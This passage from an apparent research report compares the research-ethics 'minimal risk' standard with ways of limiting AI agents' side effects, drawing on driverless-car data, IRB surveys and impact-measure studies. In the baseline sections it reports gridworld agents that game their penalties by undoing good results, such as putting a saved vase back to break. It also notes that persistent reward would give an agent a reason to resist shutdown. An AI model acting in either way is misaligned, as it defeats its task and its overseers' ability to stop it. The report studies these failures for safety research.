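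Basing the limit on the daily life of an average person in safe conditions gives everyone the same protection, including strangers the agent knows nothing about. Developers would have to describe the safe conditions, which SACHRP did not do for children. For office work, they might describe someone who keeps backups, installs security updates and has colleagues who make occasional mistakes. This standard is harder to use for specialised work. Hardly anyone encounters a corrupted hospital drug record in an ordinary week, so developers would have to compare that risk with quite different everyday harms.

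In such cases, it is easier to compare the agent with a competent human doing the same job. A hospital can check how often a good pharmacist makes a given error and require the agent to do no worse. However, this is a version of the replacement argument, so it works only when a person would otherwise have done the job. Różyńska's objection to comparisons with treatment also applies here, because patients accept a surgeon's risks in expectation of a benefit, while a bystander to an agent's work may not expect any.

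The word "competent" also matters because, as the Institute of Medicine warned, a practice can be legal and popular without being a fair standard. Its example was researchers who call hitting a child minimal risk because the state permits spanking in schools. According to its minutes, one ethics board compared a study's risks with what a child might meet "while playing in traffic". The study involved an overnight hospital stay, two intravenous lines and hours of infusions for healthy children aged six to ten, and officials later reclassified it as above minimal risk. Similarly, an agent that shares passwords is doing its job badly even if many office workers do the same.

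A developer could use both the average person and the competent human to set the limit. The risk *s* that an agent adds for each person it affects would have to be no more than *d*₀. Where a competent human would otherwise do the work at a risk of *h* to that person, *s* could not exceed *h* either. Some valuable work, such as surgery, carries a risk above *d*₀ even when the best humans do it, so it would need separate approval under this rule.

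### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Researchers have compared driverless cars, which are AI systems, with people doing the same job. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

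Waymo published larger figures of its own in September 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company put the reduction at 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Some caution is warranted because Waymo chose the method, but the independent study also found a large advantage.

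The size of an AI system's safety advantage over humans depends on which humans it is compared with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with two human benchmarks. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newest cars already had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Waymo did much better than both benchmarks, but a system only 10% better than the average driver would have done worse than the newest cars.

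Both benchmarks fall short of a fully competent driver, because real drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, based on "careful and competent human drivers". Suppose, for example, that a fifth of drivers cause half of all crashes and that everyone drives the same distance. The other drivers then crash at 62.5% of the average rate. A driverless car that crashes 20% less than average would still crash more often than these more careful drivers. One that crashes 68% less than average, as in the insurance institute's study, would crash less often than they do.

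The limit also depends on which city's drivers are used for comparison. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. Streets and traffic differ between cities, so a local comparison is a sensible way to find out whether the cars improve safety in a given city. But if the limit were "no worse than local drivers" and people in one city crashed twice as often as people in another, driverless cars would be allowed to crash twice as often there too, and pedestrians would have less protection because their city's drivers are worse.

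A good average can also hide a shift from one kind of crash to another. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the newest of these comparisons, compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can cover every company that reports crashes under a federal order, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. In earlier work on 56.7 million Waymo miles, the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Any type of crash that falls by less than the total makes up a larger share of the crashes that remain.

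That doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off, but if it did, a limit on the total would not show it. Loupia reports that Waymo's advantage was greater for pedestrians and cyclists, which is encouraging because they did not choose to ride in the car. If the total had fallen while pedestrian injuries rose, passengers would have gained at the expense of people on the street. A human benchmark for AI agents should therefore apply separately to users and bystanders.

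### When the reference moves

Comparing driverless cars with newer human-driven cars tightens the limit, because the newer cars are safer. The limit can also loosen if everyday risk rises. Suppose AI systems make convincing scam messages easy to produce, and everyone's risk of fraud goes up. If an agent may add as much fraud risk as people already face, the harm from earlier systems increases the amount of risk that later ones may add.

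In the worst case, this grows very quickly. Let *d* be the original everyday risk, and suppose each new system adds as much risk as the current level allows. The first adds *d* and makes the total 2*d*, the second adds 2*d* and makes it 4*d*, and after ten systems the total is 1,024*d*. With the limit fixed at the original level, ten systems would bring the total to only 11*d*. Systems that use a tenth of their allowance are much less alarming, but ten of them would still raise the total to about 2.6*d* under the moving limit and to 2*d* under the fixed one. (This works only while the risks are small, since no probability can exceed one.)

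The absolute standard doesn't fully prevent this. It uses the same reference group for every study, but that group's daily life can change. If fraud becomes more common for everybody, the average healthy person in safe surroundings faces more of it too. Developers would have to fix the date of the comparison as well as the group.

A fixed date also has a drawback. If cars become much safer, a limit based on the drivers of 2026 will eventually let AI systems be more dangerous than the people around them. A developer could avoid both problems by using the original level of risk or the current one, whichever is lower. The limit would then tighten as life became safer but never rise above its original level.

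The competent-human benchmark needs the same protection, because people who hand most of a job to an AI system may lose practice and make more mistakes when they do it themselves. If developers kept comparing the system with current workers, the limit on its side effects would loosen as the workers' skills declined.

### Safety policies that compare a model with what is already available

Some AI companies' safety policies have used a moving reference. They look at a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools, so the reference shifts as those tools change. These policies mostly concern severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but their reasoning is relevant to side effects too. What people can already do is a reasonable baseline for measuring added risk, since a model that repeats what is in every library changes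 very little. The comparison becomes a problem when it is also used to decide how much danger is acceptable.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its risk thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Under that test, a dangerous ability stops counting against a model once another available model has it. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can cite the other's model to argue that its own added no risk, although people would have been safer if neither model had been released.

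OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more cautious. It let OpenAI reduce its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the release and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

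These conditions slow the loosening of safeguards but don't rule it out. Staying more careful than the other developer keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the least careful company still determines how far the others may weaken their safeguards. The judgement about overall risk also depends on the baseline. The extra risk from weaker safeguards may look small compared with a world that already contains the other company's system, even if the two systems together have added a great deal of risk compared with the world before that system's release.

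The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, made it harder to excuse one risk by pointing to another. It let companies do less testing in some cases if a new model was similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company needed enough information about the reference model to make the comparison, and there had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that model's risks were unacceptable.

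Even so, "similarly safe" can let risk build up from one model to the next. If each new model is 5% riskier than the one before and then becomes the next reference, the fourteenth will be about twice as risky as the original. A company could prevent this by comparing every new model with the original reference as well as with its predecessor.

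## Which harms to count and what to compare them with

No one can decide whether an added risk is small enough without first estimating its size. A sick child in a drug trial faces dangers from the disease, the ordinary treatment and the research, but the researchers are responsible only for the dangers from the research. An AI agent likewise works in a world that other people and events keep changing. To separate out the risks of research, ethics boards measure the added risk against the participants' own circumstances, but they use an average child's life to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

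### The malaria trial

Wendler illustrates the method with an imaginary trial of a new treatment for childhood malaria. Every child receives the standard drugs, and a randomly chosen half also receive an experimental one. Doctors draw blood several times to guide the children's care. Researchers add a few draws of their own and take a little extra blood during some of the doctors' draws.

The board starts by identifying what the research adds to the care these children would get anyway. It excludes the standard drugs and the doctors' blood draws, and counts the experimental drug, the researchers' draws and the extra blood. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Risks*, a policy updated in June 2026, applies the same rule but adds that participants should still be told about the risks of standard care.

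What the research adds depends on where the trial takes place. In a country where children with malaria get no routine treatment, it adds the standard drugs too, so the board has to review them. Wendler thinks this makes sense, because perhaps nobody has checked how well the drugs work, or how toxic they are, there.

Next, the board compares each addition with the alternatives open to the same children, including going without it. An addition poses no net risk if its balance of risk and benefit is at least as good as that of every alternative. Otherwise, its net risk is how much worse that balance is, whether because the addition is more dangerous or because it is less likely to help.

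A treatment can therefore do more good than harm and still carry a net risk. Suppose the experimental drug prevents ten serious harms per thousand children and causes two, a gain of eight. If doctors could instead add a different drug that prevents twelve and causes one, a gain of eleven, the experimental drug has a net risk of three per thousand, counting all the harms as equally serious. The researchers' blood draws do nothing for the child, so their entire risk is net risk.

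Finally, the board compares the net risk with the risks that average healthy children face in daily life. Wendler tells boards not to use the child's own medical care for this comparison. Children with malaria may already have a lot of blood drawn for their care, but that doesn't make it acceptable to take more. The earlier draws may even make further ones more dangerous by increasing the chance of anaemia.

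Wendler's method uses the absolute standard only for this last comparison. The earlier comparisons use the participants' own situation because they measure what the study does to those particular children.

If benefit is measured against the participants' own alternatives, a drug that is worse than the best treatment in rich countries may pose no net risk to children who would otherwise get nothing. The uncomfortable result is that researchers could test it on those children but not on better-off ones. One remedy would be to compare every drug with the best treatment available anywhere. Wendler objects that this could deny deprived children effective treatment "in the name of protecting them", and prefers separate safeguards against exploitation. Wendler's approach seems right for measuring risk, because a treatment a child can't get doesn't affect what the child loses by joining the trial.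 But it means that a finding of no net risk doesn't show that a trial is fair.

### Can one benefit make up for another risk?

Wendler and Franklin Miller used the idea of net risk in a longer procedure, the Net Risk Test. Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, compare the test with a rival, Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's Component Analysis. Under Component Analysis, boards may not use the likely benefits of one procedure to justify the risks of another. In the malaria trial, a board could not use the hope that the experimental drug will help to justify a dangerous biopsy done purely for research. A later version of the Net Risk Test does let boards consider whether the benefits of other procedures justify a net risk.

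The stricter rule looks better for AI agents, at least when the harm is avoidable. If an agent saves its user a day's work but needlessly deletes the user's photos, the time saved shouldn't offset the loss. If the task can't be done without some risk to the photos, the case for weighing the benefit against that risk is stronger.

Bernabe and colleagues criticise both procedures for combining four jobs: describing the risks, judging their importance, reducing them and making the final decision. They think people with expert knowledge of a study should describe its risks, while the board judges them and decides. The same division would suit AI. Developers can run tests to find out what a system changes, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much change other people should accept.

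### From ordinary care to a baseline

For an AI system, a baseline can largely replace the comparisons with the child's own situation, and a threshold replaces the comparison with average children.

Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's appointment system. Three bookings in every thousand used to go missing, and now four do. With the old system as the baseline, the agent adds one lost booking per thousand. The threshold should come from a different source, such as how often bookings go missing at an average, well-run hospital.

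A baseline alone isn't enough to measure net risk, because it shows only what changed, and net risk also depends on the benefits to the person who bears the risk. If the agent halves waiting times, patients get something in return for the extra lost booking. For a bystander who gains nothing from the agent's work, as for the child giving blood for research, all of the added risk is net risk.

The hospital had an obvious baseline, but many tasks don't. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three candidates: the world as it was when the system started, as it would be if the system had never acted, and as it would be if the system stopped acting now. Penalising a system for departing from any of these baselines can give it a reason to behave badly. Designers must separately choose how to measure the departure.

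### Preventing changes made by other people

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well if only the agent changes anything. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens when other things change too, using small computer games in which an agent moves from square to square. Such games can show that an agent has a bad incentive, but not how often a real-world system would act on it.

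In one game, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried three ways of measuring change, and with two of them the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The third avoided this only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. Agents with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so in this game the penalty made things worse.

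An office agent with this baseline might restore every file that colleagues had deliberately deleted since the morning, because its penalty would apply to everyone's changes and not just its own.

Comparing with the world in which the agent never acted solves this problem. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tested this baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, since an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Without a baseline, the reward gave the agent a reason to save the sushi, because an eaten dish is no use for later tasks. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per game without the baseline and 0.05 times with it, while the amount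 of damage in the other games stayed the same.

### Undoing its own good results

The never-acted baseline creates a different problem. In another of the 2018 games, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. But in the world where the agent never acted, the vase broke, so the agent departs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can do best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

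Suppose the agent gets a one-time reward of 50 points and loses one point for every step the vase is off the belt. If 18 steps remain, it loses 18 points by leaving the vase safely off the belt, but only one or two by putting it straight back. It keeps the 50 points either way, so it scores higher by putting the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues tested eight versions of the penalty with this baseline. Five made the agent put the vase back, and one sometimes did. The other two penalised only irreversible losses, so the agent incurred no penalty for taking the vase off the belt and had no reason to put it back.

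Undoing old changes can also hurt people who rely on them. Naiff and Goel point out that other agents or humans may have since made decisions based on a change. If an agent moved a company to a new calendar last year, moving everyone back today would bring the world closer to the baseline but disrupt many meetings.

### The car that does nothing on a bend

Designers can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. With this baseline, every penalty in the 2018 study did well in the vase game.

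Inaction is a poor baseline when doing nothing would be disastrous. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an AI driver with this baseline would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. It would also face no penalty for scraping a door or bruising a passenger, even though the crash would happen only if it stopped driving.

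The problem affects any task that is dangerous to abandon halfway. If an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, stopping in the middle may leave half of them unreadable. Compared with that, an agent that finishes the move but loses one record in fifty appears to have done no damage.

The never-acted baseline isn't always safer. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) considers an agent that takes over from a human when the car is already moving. The car would also have crashed if this agent had done nothing from the start.

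### Krakovna's trade-off

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment also makes delayed harm hard to handle. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it. Designers can correct for this by predicting what would follow from each action if the agent then did nothing else, and applying the penalty when the agent acts.

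That still leaves a gap, which Vika (2020) illustrates with a driving example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. (Vika is the name under which Victoria Krakovna posts online.) An agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it accelerates, the car keeps going by default. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no penalty. Braking might even add one, because it departs from the default.

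With the never-acted baseline, the agent does have a reason to brake, because the pedestrian is unharmed in the world where the agent never set off. But the same baseline also gives it a reason to put the vase back on the belt. This trade-off arises because braking and putting the vase back both undo the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so a baseline that rewards one tends to reward the other.

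Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the point of its task. An agent that accelerates only to get somewhere should prevent the collision that would follow, but one that takes a vase off a conveyor belt to save it should not put it back. A baseline can't distinguish these cases because it contains no information about the purpose of the task.

Krakovna proposes using the never-acted baseline and making the task reward reflect the task's purpose. Designers would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for moving it. The agent would then lose more reward than it gained by putting the vase back. If that isn't feasible, designers could restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward, so that its later effects are compared with a world that includes the rescued vase.

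Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm its work causes. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection is the most serious, since a limit on side effects is of little use if it makes a system harder to stop. Lindner and colleagues suggest mapping which events are consequences of the goal and preventing the agent from undoing those events but no others. That requires a clear goal and a reliable map of causes, which are available for few real tasks.

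### Comparing outcomes or probabilities

Ethics boards compare probabilities, while the baselines above describe particular courses of events. The difference matters when chance is involved. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to let the person do so in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. The outcome of the agent's actions should therefore be compared with what would have happened on that occasion without them, though they doubt anyone can work this out except in a simulation.

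Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, an idea they take from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Small actions can have large and unpredictable effects on things like the weather, so the world with the agent will soon differ in countless ways from any single world without it. An agent penalised for all those differences would do nothing. If probabilities are compared instead, the agent isn't penalised for a storm on a particular day when the chance of a storm is the same whether or not it acts.

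But an agent could exploit a comparison of probabilities. If it stopped the person from ever touching the vase and then broke it 10% of the time itself, the risk to the vase would be unchanged, and its owner might not mind. If the agent instead protected one person's vase and broke someone else's, the second owner's risk would rise even if the overall risk stayed the same. A limit modelled on minimal risk would have to compare probabilities, but it should do so for each person separately.

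### Does a baseline need value judgements?

Krakovna and colleagues say the baseline is what happens by default, which need not be safe. If the default is bad, the agent didn't cause it. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each new setting, which these measures are meant to avoid.

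Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, think the baseline should be a safe policy that harms neither the system nor its surroundings. For a car, that might mean staying in lane at a sensible speed. Somebody would have to decide what counts as safe, probably with expert help. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for tasks that need continuous control.

Their view is more convincing for tasks like driving. The 2018 paper itself suggests "following the road" as a better default for the car, but says such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. Even "the system never acted" is ambiguous for a driverless taxi. It could mean that the taxi stayed parked, that it rolled on with nobody steering, or that a human drove the passenger instead. The human driver is the most realistic comparison, but using it means deciding what kind of driver to imagine.

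Research ethics relies on the same value judgement. Under Wendler's method, the board does not review ordinary care because it assumes that somebody has already found it appropriate for the child. Where that assumption fails, as in a country with no routine treatment, the board has to review the standard drugs as well. A developer who uses current practice as the baseline should likewise check that somebody has found it appropriate, since a hospital's old way of handling bookings, for example, may never have been approved.

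Lindner and colleagues place most of the need for value judgements in measuring how far the world has moved from the baseline. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The baseline is clear: an idle plant. But the system may choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Increasing the penalty eventually shuts the plant, and the system still has no reason to favour the oxygen if the penalty is reduced, so the designers have to specify which waste is harmful.

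This is less of a problem for a limit based on everyday risk than for a penalty on change in general. Minimal risk is a limit on harm and discomfort, so boards already have to judge which effects are bad for people. The baseline can then stay as factual as the task allows.

### Whose harms count?

The American rules require boards to weigh a study's risks to its participants but to ignore some harms. In its 1981 rule, HHS told boards not to consider "the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The National Commission had recommended this exclusion. A few commenters on the draft found it unclear and wanted it removed, and a few others supported it. The department clarified the wording and kept the exclusion.

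A developer can't just copy a system that covers only participants, because protecting bystanders is one of the main reasons for limiting AI side effects. Direct harm to bystanders is distinct from long-range effects, however. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) advises boards to consider people outside a study whom it may hurt directly. For example, someone in a vaccine trial might infect a relative, or visitors to a student residence might be exposed to an experimental system for recycling wastewater. The US government compensated people outside the Tuskegee study, in which officials left men's syphilis untreated. They included 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

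SACHRP recommends that boards review risks to bystanders only if they are greater than minimal. This is the closest research ethics comes to the limit considered in this report, because it applies the everyday-risk threshold to people who never agreed to take part. But the recommendation is advice rather than law, and the committee calls the threshold "self-evident" instead of arguing for it. The doubts about whether everyday risk can justify imposing anything on people apply fully here.

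SACHRP separates direct harm from long-range effects by asking how closely the harm follows from the research. In a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders, for example, the board should consider any stigma the results bring on the families, because the study causes that harm directly. It should leave out the harm done if politicians later use the results to put such families under surveillance, because that harm depends on a chain of other people's decisions.

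### For and against leaving out long-range effects

The main argument for the exclusion is that boards are bad at predicting what society will do with a discovery. They also have no agreed way to decide which uses would be harmful. One reader of a post by PRIM&R, an American organisation for people who work in research ethics, recalled a discussion that suggested some board staff would see research supporting gun control as harmful. Boards allowed to weigh how findings might be used could block studies because they disliked the likely conclusions.

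In the post, Elisa Hurley, the organisation's executive director, argues that AI research makes the exclusion harder to defend. A model that learns from records of unfair treatment may repeat the unfairness wherever people use it, and may be too opaque for anyone to see why. Hurley also says that the public pays for much research and can expect scientists to think about its consequences. Researchers at Stanford University must address the possible social harms of their AI projects to get funding. This separate review suggests that long-range effects can be considered without ethics boards having to judge them.

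The exclusion is also one-sided, because boards weigh a study's risks against the importance of the knowledge it will produce. They can therefore count the good that the knowledge may do while ignoring the harm it may do. The reader who mentioned gun control thought some knowledge could have negative importance, and that boards could already take this into account.

For AI agents, the exclusion makes sense when harm comes from other people's use of accurate information. Suppose a council asks an agent which bus routes lose money, reads its report and closes one of them. Some passengers are worse off, but the council is responsible for that decision. If the closure counted as the agent's side effect, the agent could lower its side-effect score by leaving the route's losses out of the report, and few people would want an AI system to influence public policy that way.

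If the agent's report undercounts passengers who pay in cash, however, the agent has contributed to the closure by misleading the council. The link may be hard to prove for any one route, but the same model could be writing reports for hundreds of councils. An effect that looks remote in a single case can be quite predictable across all of them, and a developer could find the error by checking many reports together. Hurley's worry about unfair models is of this kind.

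Developers also shouldn't treat a harm as remote just because it happens late. If an agent leaves a private folder open to strangers and the contents leak months later, the leak is still a direct result of what the agent did.

Some accurate information, such as instructions for making a more contagious virus, is too dangerous to trust every recipient with. A strict version of the exclusion would ignore the harm because it would depend on somebody else's decision. Research has an exception for such cases. As Hurley notes, the US National Institutes of Health separately oversees studies whose results people could readily misuse. AI developers would need a similar exception, with its own rules, because comparing such a risk with everyday risks would not tell them much.

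## How to compare a risk with everyday risks, and how consistently boards do it

Once an ethics board knows which risks a study adds, it has to decide whether they exceed the risks of daily life. The American rules contain no method for doing this. Levine and colleagues note that regulators deliberately left the judgement to each board, in keeping with the National Commission's commitment to local control. Boards have mostly relied on intuition, and they often reach different conclusions about the same procedure.

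### What 188 board chairs decided by intuition

In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) surveyed the chairs of American boards that review studies of children. They interviewed 188 of the 224 eligible chairs by telephone between May and August 2002. The chairs placed each procedure on a list at one of three levels: minimal risk, slightly above it (a "minor increase"), or higher still. For most procedures, they were told to assume that the subjects were healthy 11-year-olds and that the procedure was done only for research. The interviewers did not define minimal risk, because the chairs were supposed to know the rules already.

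When a study offers children no direct benefit, the middle level lets boards approve a minor increase over minimal risk. The study must be likely to produce knowledge about the children's own disorder or condition, which healthy children usually don't have. If the risk is any higher, boards cannot approve the study.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
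| One blood draw (10 ml) | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Weekly blood draws for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 65% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because chairs could answer "don't know".)

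The single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs called minimal risk. They disagreed most about the allergy skin test, in which a nurse pricks the skin with small amounts of substances that may cause a reaction. Shah and colleagues considered this test routine, so they thought the 70% of chairs who placed it above minimal risk were contradicting the regulation. That criticism seems too strong, because doctors give skin tests to children who may have allergies, and a healthy child's check-up doesn't normally include one.

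The chairs' answers did not differ significantly by profession, years of experience on a board, or whether the board included a paediatrician. But chairs aged 60 or over tended to put procedures in lower risk categories than chairs under 50 did. Most chairs (62%) said they relied on the federal definition "a great deal". These chairs were more likely than those who hardly used it to put some procedures, including the blood draw and the sex survey, in a higher risk category.

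The chairs also judged a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle. When the procedure was done without sedation, 2% called it minimal risk for healthy children and 6% did for ill children who had already had many, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was much larger at the top of the scale, where 78% judged the procedure to be more than a minor increase over minimal risk for healthy children and 56% did for ill ones.

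Shah and colleagues suspected that some chairs were using the relative standard. The chairs' answers are also consistent with their having expected an experienced child to be less frightened. Less fear would lower the risk itself, which the absolute standard also takes into account.

Chairs also disagreed about what counts as a benefit. Sixty per cent would count psychological counselling that the research didn't require as a direct benefit to the child, and 10% would count payment, even though federal guidance says boards should not.

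The survey may overstate how much boards disagree. Each chair answered alone, about a procedure described in a few words, whereas a real board can discuss a full study plan and consult a specialist.

### Later evidence on boards

Boards' actual decisions vary as well. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that researchers submitted the same study to 68 hospitals. Most boards gave it an expedited review, some decided it was exempt, and 17% required a review by the full board. Approval took from one to 303 days. Expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, five days longer than full reviews. These figures show that boards disagreed about how much scrutiny the study needed. They don't prove that 17% thought it exceeded minimal risk, because a board can require a full review for other reasons.

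Board members agree much more about which kinds of research are riskier. Kolstoe, Durning and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking Research Methodology by Risk*, asked board members and researchers to rate 31 research methods from 1 (not at all risky) to 10 (extremely risky). The 283 respondents ranked the methods in a similar order whatever their role or region. They rated early drug trials and studies of treatments for mental illness riskiest, with average scores above 7.5.

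Two boards can both rank a skin test between a blood draw and a lumbar puncture, yet disagree about whether it falls within minimal risk. In the 2002 survey, chairs largely agreed about the blood draw and the lumbar puncture but not about the procedures in between, which is consistent with this. About 80% of Kolstoe and colleagues' respondents worked in Britain, Australia or New Zealand and only 1% in North America, so their survey doesn't show whether American boards have become more consistent. Many of those who left comments objected that risk depends on the context, including the participants and the researchers' experience.

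Expert opinion on some procedures now differs from what most chairs said in 2002. Donna Snyder, writing in *Inside Precision Medicine*, lists a single lumbar puncture as a minor increase over minimal risk, but about four in five chairs had rated it riskier than that for healthy children. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* compares MRI scans with the everyday experiences of healthy children and concludes that the scan itself is minimal risk but sedation and injected contrast agents are not. Fewer than half the chairs had called an unsedated scan minimal risk.

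Board members may be reluctant to approve a study even when they agree that it is minimal risk. The obstetrician Amina White and colleagues surveyed 93 board members and 39 board administrators about research with pregnant participants, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Often Reluctant to Approve Inclusion of Pregnant Participants in Research*. Many members were reluctant to let pregnant women enrol in studies that they considered minimal risk and legally permissible. Some admitted that they were following the usual practice of excluding pregnant women without asking researchers to justify it, a habit that better measurement of risk wouldn't change.

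Wendler, who worked on the 2002 survey, later told Relias Media that "we don't know for sure" how boards now handle risk in studies of children. Wendler suspected that they mostly allow very low risks and reject higher ones. Wendler also urged researchers to give boards data instead of just asserting that a procedure is minimal risk.

### How dangerous is a car trip?

Shah and colleagues thought many chairs were mistaken about risk as well as inconsistent. Their main example was the drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. They wrote that a child faces about the same risk of death on one rush-hour car trip across town, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury. If so, the 59% of chairs who thought the study's risk far exceeded everyday risk were badly wrong.

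But that figure for the car trip can't be right. Suppose parents drive 1,000 children to and from school in rush-hour traffic on 180 days a year. Each child makes 360 trips, so at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip, three or four of them would die every year. Shah and colleagues took the figure from a government report on children's well-being. Such reports usually give deaths per year, so the researchers may have mistaken a yearly rate for the risk of a single trip.

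In 2005, Wendler and other colleagues published a much lower estimate in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They put the risk of death on one of the riskier car trips at about 0.6 per million for younger children. At that rate, one child at the imaginary school would die about every five years, even if every trip were one of the riskier ones.

Under the lower estimate, the drug study's risk of death, ten per million, is about 17 times the risk of the riskier car trip. The chairs who called the study's risk more than a minor increase over everyday risk now look sensible, and the 7% who called it minimal look mistaken.

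Press coverage of the 2005 paper included figures that are just as hard to interpret. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees*, which summarises a *Washington Post* article, puts the daily risk of accidental death at 1 in 100,000 for people aged 15 to 19. At that rate, accidents would kill about 1 in 274 of them every year, which is far too many to be plausible. The summary also puts children's risk of going to hospital with an injury at up to 1 in 250, without giving a period. This can't be a daily risk, because the average child would then go to hospital more than once a year.

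The *Post* used these figures to argue that boards routinely reject experiments much safer than daily life. That may be true of some experiments, but the argument depends on stating everyday risks in the right units. Confusing a risk per day with a risk per year introduces an error of a factor of 365, enough to make an unacceptable study look minimal-risk. Before using an everyday risk as a limit, a board should check which activity it describes, whose risk it is, and whether it is per trip, per day or per year.

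### Comparing harms level by level

In *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), Rid, Emanuel and Wendler proposed a method to replace unaided intuition. It has four steps:

1. List the harms that the procedure might cause.
2. Place each harm on a scale of seven levels, from negligible to catastrophic.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of an equally serious harm from an acceptable everyday activity.

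If each harm from the procedure is about as likely as the same harm from the everyday activity, or less likely, the procedure is no riskier than the activity. This method compares each harm only with harms of the same kind, so nobody has to decide how many bruises are as bad as one broken leg.

Rid and colleagues began with a five-level scale and expanded it to seven after consulting clinicians, ethicists and other experts. A harm's level depends on things like how unpleasant it is, how long it lasts, how much treatment it needs, whether the person can adapt to it and what they can no longer do. A headache is a small harm because it may spoil only a day's hiking, while paraplegia is severe because it permanently rules out many activities and goals.

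They tested the method on an allergy skin test and a liver biopsy, in which a doctor pushes a needle through the skin to take a sample of the liver. The table gives their estimates per 100,000 and includes only some of the biopsy's 18 possible harms.

| Level | Everyday harm | Everyday likelihood | Skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise | About 100,000 | Brief pain: about 100,000 | Brief mild pain: about 100,000 |
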